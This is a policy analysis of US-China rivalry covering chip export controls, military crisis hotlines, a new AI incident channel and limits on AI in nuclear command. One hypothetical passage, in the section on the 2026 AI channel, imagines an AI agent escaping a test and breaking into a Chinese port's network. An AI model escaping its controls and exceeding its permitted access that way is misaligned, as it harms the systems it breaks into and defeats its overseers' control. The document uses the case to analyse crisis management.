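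Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 2,400, half the 2023 limit of 4,800. In April 2025 the administration required licences for it anyway, which stopped sales, but in July it promised to grant them.

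China's military had not changed its behaviour in those three months. But American manufacturers had begun to run short of rare earths, which they need for cars, electronics and weapons, because Beijing had restricted exports of several of these metals shortly before Washington blocked the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 reversal to a deal on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia also agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. If Washington would allow the sales in return for a payment, Chinese officials had reason to doubt that it had restricted them because of military danger.

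Much the same happened that autumn, on a larger scale. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that companies may not ship controlled goods to without a licence. In September 2025 it extended these restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed organisations, a change known as the affiliates rule. In October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government suspended its new measure for a year.

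BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) comes closer to a complete off-ramp than anything else in this history. It is especially strong on restoration, because the affiliates rule was to return automatically on November 10, 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. But BIS set no condition for China in the document and promised only to keep evaluating American interests. The real condition was that China keep its own rare earth controls suspended, which Washington could easily check by seeing whether rare earths kept arriving. In November 2026 both sides extended the arrangement to January 10, 2027, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) record.

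The arrangement has therefore lasted more than a year, longer than most recent promises between the two governments. But each side is holding back mainly because the other can hurt it, so neither has learned much about the other's intentions. Bresnick thinks the rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a technological détente.

Trump then went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip that scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score. In January 2026, nine months after Washington blocked the H20, a new rule replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for such sales with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000.

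Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. This time Beijing held back, restricting imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Some still got through, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, so the halt is poorer evidence about either government than Beijing's earlier reluctance to buy. A buyer values relief from controls less if it expects the seller to withdraw it, and Bresnick writes that China knows Washington could cut off the chips at any time.

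The day before Kress spoke, BIS had announced its rule on rented computing. In May, BIS (2026) had reminded exporters that they already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But Chinese companies could still rent chips that others owned, and ByteDance and Alibaba trained models this way abroad. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to divert the chips. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

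The rule partly responded to suspected cheating. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore and Malaysia have opened investigations. If Washington had tightened the controls only on smugglers, it would have shown Beijing a properly conditional threat. But the rule also covers companies that had been renting chips legally, and it came a week after China extended its suspension of the rare-earth controls.

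China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that violated the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later the same ministry made a concession on metals. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that it extended its suspension of a general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027. It kept its ban on sales to the American military. China has thus divided its controls into a fixed part that covers military use and a general part that it can trade away, which Washington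 has not clearly done with chips.

These changes give Beijing little reason to think that compliance brings relief. Washington eased the H20 and affiliates restrictions after China restricted rare earth exports, and it approved the H200 after a summit and months of lobbying by Nvidia. It made none of these changes because China had kept chips away from its armed forces. A Chinese official would reasonably conclude that retaliation works, and perhaps that Trump's goodwill helps.

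### Who could promise to lift a control?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS impose or remove a control without first giving the public notice or a chance to comment. The executive branch can therefore grant relief easily, but it can also restore the restrictions overnight.

In November it was unclear who was in charge of export controls. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, yet BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just complained that Commerce was late to stop Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. A Chinese negotiator would have to conclude that only Trump's promises count, and that they will hold only until he leaves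 office.

Some members of Congress want to limit a president's power to ease the controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress 30 days to block a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, much as it can block a large arms sale. The SAFE Chips Act, a Senate bill from December 2025, would bar Commerce for 30 months from licensing any chip better than those it allowed at the time, which would rule out the H200. In mid-November 2026 the Associated Press still described congressional review of chip licences as a proposal.

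Other bills would not limit easing. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, would extend BIS's authority to cloud services, as Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Another proposal would have Commerce track the location of AI chips. Its supporters want to catch smugglers, but tracking could also help an off-ramp, because a government that knows where the chips are can verify more of a buyer's promises.

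Congressional review would make relief harder to promise. It might also make relief more credible once granted, since Beijing would know that Congress had been given a chance to object. The Iran deal suggests that this benefit is small. Majorities in both houses opposed that deal when Congress reviewed it in 2015. They failed to block it, but it did not last long after Obama left office. A law that itself set out the condition and the relief would be more durable, but none of these bills does that.

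### Would chip sales make China less willing to attack?

Some critics of the controls would ease them unconditionally. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), Thompson proposed in effect to rebuild the silicon shield by letting Chinese companies buy TSMC's best chips again. His colleague Rangoola, in *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs*, summarises this as a proposal to unlock China's potential in AI and so make China as dependent on Taiwan as the United States is.

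Bresnick accepts that American controls have weakened the silicon shield, but he opposes easing them. He argues that China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, well before the 2022 controls, and have spent heavily on domestic production since. They now want to buy foreign chips while working to replace them. Beijing has told data centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and has told chip factories to get half of their tools domestically. In his view, American sales help China through its shortage without creating lasting dependence.

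The H200 episode partly tests the two positions, because TSMC makes that chip in Taiwan. Washington offered to sell it and Beijing limited what Chinese companies could buy, which supports Bresnick's position. Thompson's side can reply that China had learned from four years of controls not to rely on American supply, and that an offer in 2021 might have gone differently. That may be true, but Washington cannot now easily persuade China to rely on that supply again.

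China is giving up American chips even though its own supply is limited. Bresnick cites a report that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which he puts at less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors will produce. The H200s in Hong Kong equal 80% of that number, and each is probably more powerful than a Huawei chip, since Bresnick thinks even China's best products lag behind foreign ones. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November. For now, China would gain a great deal from American supply. How much it would lose in a war depends on how much its leaders let companies rely on that supply, and so far they have kept that reliance small.

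Easing the controls also has a military drawback. The Chinese army wants to use AI to combine data from many sensors, choose targets faster and coordinate swarms of drones. Bresnick expects more American chips to help it do so, either directly through middlemen or through models that civilian firms train on them. He admits that some of these uses, such as recognising objects in images, do not need advanced chips, and he describes the controls as a way to delay China, not stop it.

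Suppose, on the invented scale used earlier, that Beijing puts the expected harm of waiting at 45 and that of war at 50, with 8 of those 50 points coming from the loss of Taiwan's AI chips. If export controls have already cut off the chips, the harm of war is only 42 and Beijing attacks. If Washington sells the chips, the harm of war returns to 50 and Beijing waits. But if the chips also strengthen China's army enough to take 10 points off, the harm of war falls to 40, which is worse than if Washington had sold nothing. Thompson's argument works only if dependence grows faster than military strength, so the two sides would have to agree on whether it does. The opposite seems more likely, because Beijing is restricting imports while its army looks for American chips.

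Unconditional sales would thus be a poor way to reassure Beijing. A promise to lift all the controls would not be believable, but a narrower offer might be. Washington could keep its general limit, admit that the limit exists to preserve a lead, and offer relief only for listed civilian uses of rented computing. In return, Chinese customers would accept inspections, and the relief would lapse every year unless both governments renewed it. China might well refuse, since inspectors would learn how much computing power its companies use, but if it accepted, it would for once see compliance bring relief.

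An arrangement that tied chip sales to China's behaviour toward Taiwan would be easier to verify, because radar can show whether Chinese aircraft stay on their own side of the strait's centreline. But Washington would then be supplying computing power to the country whose attack it hopes to prevent, in return for restraint that Beijing could end within hours. Beijing would also learn that it could raise the pressure on Taiwan and then ease it in exchange for chips.

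## Would crisis channels work in a clash near Taiwan?

Crisis channels let two militaries explain a collision or a stray missile before either responds to it as an attack. Unlike the measures discussed so far, they address a clash that neither government has chosen. They are useful to Beijing whatever it believes about Washington's long-term plans for Taiwan, which may make them the easiest of the five measures to arrange. The two governments have set up at least six since 1998, but Chinese officials did not take American calls in several of the worst incidents.

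### The existing channels

| Channel and starting year | Who uses it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential hotline, 1998 | The two presidents | Direct calls on any subject |
| Maritime consultations, 1998 | Naval and air officers, at scheduled meetings | Reviewing past encounters and ways to make them safer |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | Defence ministers and other senior officials | Secure calls, which one side requests and the other accepts |
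| Rules for encounters, 2014 | Ships' captains and, since 2015, pilots | Keeping a safe distance, stating intentions by radio, not aiming weapons |
| Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, 2020 | Mid-level defence officials | Agreeing how to communicate in a crisis |
| Theatre-commander calls, 2024 | The American commander in the Pacific and Chinese regional commanders | Discussing operations in a region |

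The maritime consultations and the working group are meetings, so they can help the two sides prepare for an incident but cannot carry an urgent message. The rules for encounters are voluntary, but they apply when two ships meet and their officers talk from bridge to bridge by radio. American officers have often described these exchanges as professional.

A call between theatre commanders seems best suited to a clash near Taiwan, because they control the ships and aircraft in the area. The first such call took place in September 2024 between Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander, and General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. Taiwan falls under the Eastern Theatre Command, so Paparo would have to reach a different general.

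Taipei is worse off. In December 2015 it opened a hotline between its mainland affairs office and the matching office in Beijing, but Beijing stopped using the line in June 2016, after Tsai Ing-wen took office.

### What happened when Washington called

American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade on May 7, 1999, a year after the two governments agreed on the presidential hotline. President Clinton called the strike a mistake and tried to phone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for a week.

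On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from Hainan, an island off southern China. The fighter's pilot died, and the EP-3's crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. Chinese officials did not answer or return the first calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, although he was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers. About twelve hours passed before an assistant foreign minister met him. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after Prueher signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death. Officers did not discuss the collision in the maritime consultations until September. Diplomats settled the crisis without a working military channel, which is somewhat reassuring. But Washington had a strong reason to be patient while China held the crew, and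 the collision happened in peacetime, far from any large exercise.

The most successful use of a crisis channel on record addressed a danger perceived mainly in Beijing. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on October 30 to tell him that the United States was not going to attack. Milley later testified to the Senate that the defence secretary had directed the effort, that eight people sat in on the call, and that China asked on December 31 for another. He spoke to Li again on January 8, 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol.

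In those calls, Milley gave China the kind of assurance Schelling had in mind. China did not act on its fear, though it may never have planned to. The eight-day delay between the Chinese request and the second call is also worrying. After *Peril*, a 2021 book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, described Milley as promising to warn Li if an attack was coming, Trump and several Republicans accused him of treason. A future chairman might hesitate to make a similar call, or insist on explicit approval from the president first.

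China has cut off military talks with the United States in anger over Taiwan. On August 5, 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taipei, it cancelled the planned talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime consultations. Its forces were still exercising around the island, so it withdrew the means of explaining an accident just when one was most likely.

Six months later an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese defence ministry declined, and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, refused to meet Austin in Singapore that June while Li remained under American sanctions.

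Biden and Xi restored military talks at their meeting in California in November 2023. A year later China's defence minister declined to meet Austin in Laos, the first breakdown in the talks since they resumed, as Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

The rules for encounters also have a mixed record. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years combined, even though the air rules had existed since 2015. It reported fewer after the California meeting. Beijing can evidently restrain its pilots when it wants to, which suggests that many of the earlier close passes were deliberate pressure that a hotline would not have prevented.

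### Why Chinese officials don't pick up

An American defence secretary who calls China's defence minister reaches someone with a similar title but much less power, who conducts military diplomacy but commands no forces. The Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi chairs, commands them. In a crisis, its members must agree on an account of what happened and a position on it before anyone may speak to foreigners. An official who answered earlier could say little, and could ruin his career by saying the wrong thing. Silence in the first hours may therefore mean that China's leaders have not decided what to say, but an American officer waiting for an answer could easily take it as a sign of hostile intent.

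Xi's purges have probably made this worse. He removed Li Shangfu in October 2023, and in October 2025 the party expelled General Lin Xiangyang, who had led the Eastern Theatre Command. Paparo can't build a working relationship with a counterpart who is removed, and the replacement has seen what happens to generals who lose Xi's trust. Steve Tsang worries that nobody can safely tell Xi an attack would fail, and the same worry applies to reporting a captain's mistake. If a Chinese ship caused a collision, the officers who knew this would have a reason to blame the Americans.

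Chinese officials also object to crisis channels on principle. They have told American counterparts that such a channel is like a seat belt that makes a speeding driver feel safe enough to drive faster. In their view, the danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China, and the remedy is for those ships and aircraft to leave. When asked in Singapore in 2023 about avoiding accidents, Li Shangfu said other countries should mind their own business.

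The objection is logically sound, but a channel that halves the chance of an encounter escalating raises the total danger only if it more than doubles the number of encounters. Nothing in the record suggests that the United States increases its patrols that much when channels are working. The Pentagon kept sending patrols after talks stopped in August 2022. Beijing may also have a less principled reason to prefer some risk. Washington might send fewer ships if it can't be sure of controlling an accident, and a reliable hotline would weaken that pressure.

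### The memorandum and the AI channel of 2026

Officials from both countries were discussing better communication before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to sources cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the visit ended with a pledge that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an effort to make stability depend on more than the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

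The crisis communications working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the U.S. side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the Chinese military's bureau for the Americas and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Officials at this level can draft a procedure, but they can't promise that a general will answer. The group is supposed to meet every year. It first met in October 2020, but a Chinese defence ministry statement published by Global Times (2026) counted this as its fourth meeting.

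Progress on the memorandum was slow before the presidents met in Shenzhen. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that attributed the delay to splits within the Trump administration. If that is correct, Washington was the reluctant side this time. Stephen Orlins, who heads the National Committee on United States-China Relations, said on November 6 that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Paparo might visit China soon, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026). A week later the Chinese defence ministry did not confirm the visits when asked. No American commander in the Pacific has visited China since 2015.

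The Shenzhen summit on November 19 ended without any announcement of a signing. Describing what the trip had achieved, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed an understanding on human control of military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that officers from both countries met in Shanghai that week for the maritime consultations and reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules. As of December 5, 2026, the memorandum appears unsigned. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

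The September summit also produced two agreements on AI, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence", or SI. The White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone. Bessent had focused on creating the channel in talks just before the summit. In a speech on November 10, he said the dialogue would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump was less enthusiastic, having said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because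 he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Suppose that an AI agent at an American company escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese port across the strait from Taiwan. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States during a tense week and suspect preparations for war. Washington could use the AI channel to warn Beijing early that the agent is acting without orders and to share details that help the port shut it out, which would give Beijing a reason to wait. But Washington would have to admit an embarrassing failure within hours and reveal something about how the system works. Beijing would face the same choice if the agent were Chinese.

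Nobody has said publicly which incidents call for an alert. On November 17 it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Shenzhen the presidents discussed superintelligence and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. But the two governments have so far only agreed to build the channel, and they are not known to have tested it or to have held a session of the dialogue by the November deadline.

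### An uncrewed boat hits a frigate

Suppose that at two in the morning an uncrewed, self-steering American patrol boat strikes a Chinese frigate 60 kilometres east of Taiwan. The boat's fuel catches fire and two Chinese sailors die. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive drone boats, so the frigate's captain has good reason to suspect an attack. The calls might go as follows.

| Time | Who calls whom | What the caller must know | How the call can fail |
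|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | The frigate radios the boat, and a remote operator should answer | That the boat is American and carried no explosives | The crash or Chinese jamming has cut the operator's link |
| First hour | The operator's headquarters alerts Paparo, who asks for the commander of the Eastern Theatre | Whether the software, the operator or the frigate caused the collision | The boat's records are incomplete, and the Chinese headquarters has no instructions |
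| Next few hours | The US defence secretary asks for China's defence minister on the telephone link | Whether other American boats nearby have stopped | The minister cannot speak until the party leadership has a position |
| By morning | Trump asks for Xi | What Washington will admit, and what it wants Beijing to refrain from doing | Chinese media have already called the collision an attack |

The 2014 rules assume that both ships have people on the bridge. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also defines a warship partly by its having a crew under military discipline, so Beijing could argue that an uncrewed boat is not a warship and lacks a warship's immunity. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the US Navy ship that had launched it radioed for its return. The Chinese sailors ignored the request, and China handed the drone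 back five days later. The incident is only a partial precedent, because nobody had died and nobody could have mistaken the drone for a bomb.

An apology alone would not help the frigate's captain much, since an attacker would also claim the collision was an accident. He needs something he can check. If Paparo says every uncrewed American boat within 200 kilometres has stopped its engines, the Chinese can confirm it by radar within minutes. This is close to a costly signal, because an attacker who stopped the boats would be giving up the rest of the attack.

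Washington would also have to call Taipei at once. Taiwan's radar may hold the best record of the collision, and its forces will be deciding whether to go on alert. Beijing may suspect that the boat was Taiwanese, and Taipei has no direct line to Beijing to deny it. An alert sent through the new AI channel could reach officials who don't control any ships, though the channel might look suitable because software was steering the boat.

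Suppose a warning gets through only if four things happen: American headquarters learns the facts quickly, someone with authority agrees to share them, Chinese leaders allow an officer to answer, and his report reaches the ships. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the warning gets through about 41% of the time. A second route that depends on the same decision by Chinese leaders, but is otherwise separate, raises this to about 61%. More routes can't raise it above 80%, because they all need Chinese leaders' permission. If a crisis over Taiwan reduces the chance of permission to 30%, the limit falls to 30%.

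So the memorandum would matter most if it authorised duty officers in advance to talk without waiting for their leaders. It could name officers at the Eastern Theatre Command and in Hawaii who may exchange basic facts at any hour, such as whose vessel was involved and whether other vessels have stopped. It could also extend the 2014 rules to uncrewed vessels. Neither side has published a draft, and Xi would have to delegate authority that Chinese leaders have kept to themselves.

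### Hotlines between other rivals

American and Soviet experience suggests such arrangements can work. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy. The two governments opened a teletype hotline the next year. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying toward the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war.

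India and Pakistan have long had a hotline between the generals who direct their military operations, and their offices use it routinely. On May 10, 2025, after four days of fighting, the Pakistani general called his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop that afternoon. The hotline had not prevented the fighting, and pressure from Washington helped end it. But each general knew whom to call and had the authority to carry out what they agreed.

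The Cold War parallel to the maritime consultations is the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Dangerous incidents became less common afterwards, and the two navies held yearly reviews almost without a break, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They treated the reviews as a naval matter, whereas Beijing treats the equivalent meetings as a sign of how relations stand, so it cancels them when relations are bad.

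In *Call Me, Maybe?*, a 2023 study for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl considers hotlines a fairly cheap way to reduce the risk of a catastrophic war, but sees China's reluctance to use them as a serious weakness. The historical cases are also a selective sample, because they come from pairs of rivals who answered each other's calls. Governments that keep a line working usually want to avoid war already, so we can't credit the line with all of the peace that follows.

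### A planned attack, and talks as leverage

Sceptics point out that a hotline can't stop a war that one side has planned, so crisis channels do nothing about the ambitious China that worries Kuo and colleagues. A channel might even help an attacker. Beijing could use it to assure Washington that a fleet assembling for war was only holding an exercise, and an American president who wanted to believe this might respond a day late. Washington should therefore keep judging Chinese intentions by satellite pictures of ports and airfields, and both sides should use the line for facts that the other can verify.

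The complaint about leverage has more evidence behind it. China cut off military exchanges after American arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010, before it did so over Pelosi's visit, and its refusal in Laos followed the same pattern. Beijing can use talks as leverage because Washington usually wants them more, and each time American officials press for a meeting, Beijing can demand more in return. If Washington then delayed an arms sale to keep the talks alive, Taiwan would lose weapons for the sake of a channel that Beijing could stop answering the next day.

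The November 2026 talks went ahead while Trump was holding back the $14 billion arms package. If he approves it and Chinese officers still attend the next round, that will be better evidence of a durable channel than a signature on the memorandum. Washington can reduce the danger a little without Beijing's agreement by programming its uncrewed boats to broadcast in Chinese who owns them and whether they are armed, and to stop when they lose contact with their operators.

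## What would limits on AI in nuclear command achieve?

A hotline is most useful in the first hours of a clash, when both governments may still want to stop. If the fighting continued, officers on each side would have to judge within minutes, from incomplete data, whether the other was about to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear command is the network of people, sensors, computers and communication links that produces those judgements and carries a leader's orders. The US and China have promised that humans will make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but software in other parts of the network could still contribute to a nuclear war.

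### From warning to launch

The American system is better documented than the Chinese one. It works in roughly six steps.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Would human control over the decision cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missiles | Pick out faint or unusual launches | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | Combine sensor data and intelligence into one estimate | No |
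| Advice | Commanders brief the president on the options | Draft the options and predict the enemy's response | No |
| Decision | The president orders a strike or waits | Choose in the president's place | Yes |
| Transmission | Headquarters sends coded orders, which crews check | Route messages around damaged links, spot fakes | Probably not |
| Launch | Crews carry out the order | Fire without a crew | Only if launching counts as part of the decision |

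A missile from China would take about half an hour to reach the American mainland. Warning, assessment and advice would use up much of that time, so the president might have ten minutes or less to decide. That is too little time for anyone to check raw radar data, so the president would rely on a summary. A rule that covers only the decision would not restrict the use of AI to produce that summary.

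In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. If a program had done Petrov's job and passed the warning up as confirmed, the Soviet leader would still have decided whether to retaliate, which would have satisfied a rule requiring human control.

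People under time pressure also tend to accept a machine's output. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had very little time, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

However, banning AI in the earlier steps could make things worse. In November 1979, screens at the American warning centre showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers found the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly. Software that compared these sources automatically might find such an error sooner and leave the president more time. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

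### How a war over Taiwan could cause a false alarm

China says it will never use nuclear weapons first. Its planners therefore worry about losing their weapons before they can retaliate, and a conventional war over Taiwan could easily look like the start of an attempt to destroy those weapons.

The DF-26, a Chinese missile that can reach the American bases on Guam, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American commanders would want to destroy its launchers early in a war, along with the radars and headquarters that direct them, but they might not know which launchers carried nuclear warheads. Officers in Beijing would see part of their nuclear force destroyed and would have to guess whether the United States had intended it.

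The same problem exists in reverse. American infrared satellites detect nuclear missile launches and also help defend ships and bases against conventional missiles. China would have a good military reason to blind them, but Washington could interpret this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

Chinese leaders may also have less time to think than they once did. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military describes satellites that can detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. According to the report, China wants to be able to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. A country that plans to launch on warning cannot wait to see whether the warning is real, as it could if it planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate.

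Suppose a warning program flags 95% of real nuclear attacks and raises a false alarm on only 1% of days in peacetime tests. On a bad day of the war, Chinese officers put the chance of an American nuclear strike at 2%, and then the program raises an alarm. If its peacetime error rate still held, the chance of a real attack would be about 66%. But American aircraft are bombing missile bases and radars, which the program learned to classify as the start of a nuclear attack. If its false-alarm rate has risen to 40%, the chance is only about 5%. An officer who relies on the test results will therefore greatly overestimate the danger. These figures are invented, but developers do face this problem, because they have no data from a war between two nuclear powers on which to train or test such a program.

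The error could also start outside nuclear command. American software that selects conventional targets could alarm Beijing by listing too many DF-26 launchers, and no limit on AI in nuclear command would apply to that software.

### What the two governments have promised

Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extended the promise to parts of warning, assessment and advice. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. Beijing did not accept at first, and in July it suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan.

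Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, four months later, on November 16, 2024. Both governments' accounts of the meeting affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Officials and scholars often overstate this agreement. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Patricia Kim writes that the two countries pledged to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems. The Lima wording would allow AI in every step except the decision to use nuclear weapons.

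Congress put a different rule into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The act made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the requirement of "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The rule covers transmission and launch, which the Lima sentence arguably does not, but it barely addresses warning or assessment. It binds only the United States and sets no penalty.

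Most other countries want more, and have backed two non-binding resolutions in the UN General Assembly. The first, in December 2024, covered military AI in general and passed by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The second, a year later, dealt specifically with AI in nuclear command and urged nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and oversight. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it and China did not support it, although both had accepted the principle of human control in Lima a year earlier.

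The latest commitment is known mainly from a television interview. On November 20, 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. Neither government has published a text or, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), explained how the understanding would work.

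Beijing's account of the meeting does not confirm Bessent's. Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He did not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons, and he had used the same phrase in Washington two months earlier, as Stan reported in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Trump spoke more vaguely of guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but Chinese officials could still deny that Xi had agreed to anything specific.

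| Commitment | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out | American policy under Biden |
| Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | In both governments' published accounts |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Checking orders and carrying out the president's decision | American law, without a penalty |
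| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" | Bessent's spoken account |

If Bessent is right, the understanding is much wider than the one reached in Lima because it includes conventional war. It might apply to software that picks missile launchers to bomb. But it is weaker in another way, since a human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. An officer who switches on a swarm of drones on Monday is arguably involved in their attacks on Wednesday. Bessent also described the scope in two ways, first as *any* military decision and then as only *major* actions, and he defined neither.

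Even the name of the technology is open to dispute. The White House said that Xi had agreed to its term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Chinese texts still use "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to evade a limit on "super intelligence" could claim that it did not cover the ordinary pattern-recognition software in a radar station.

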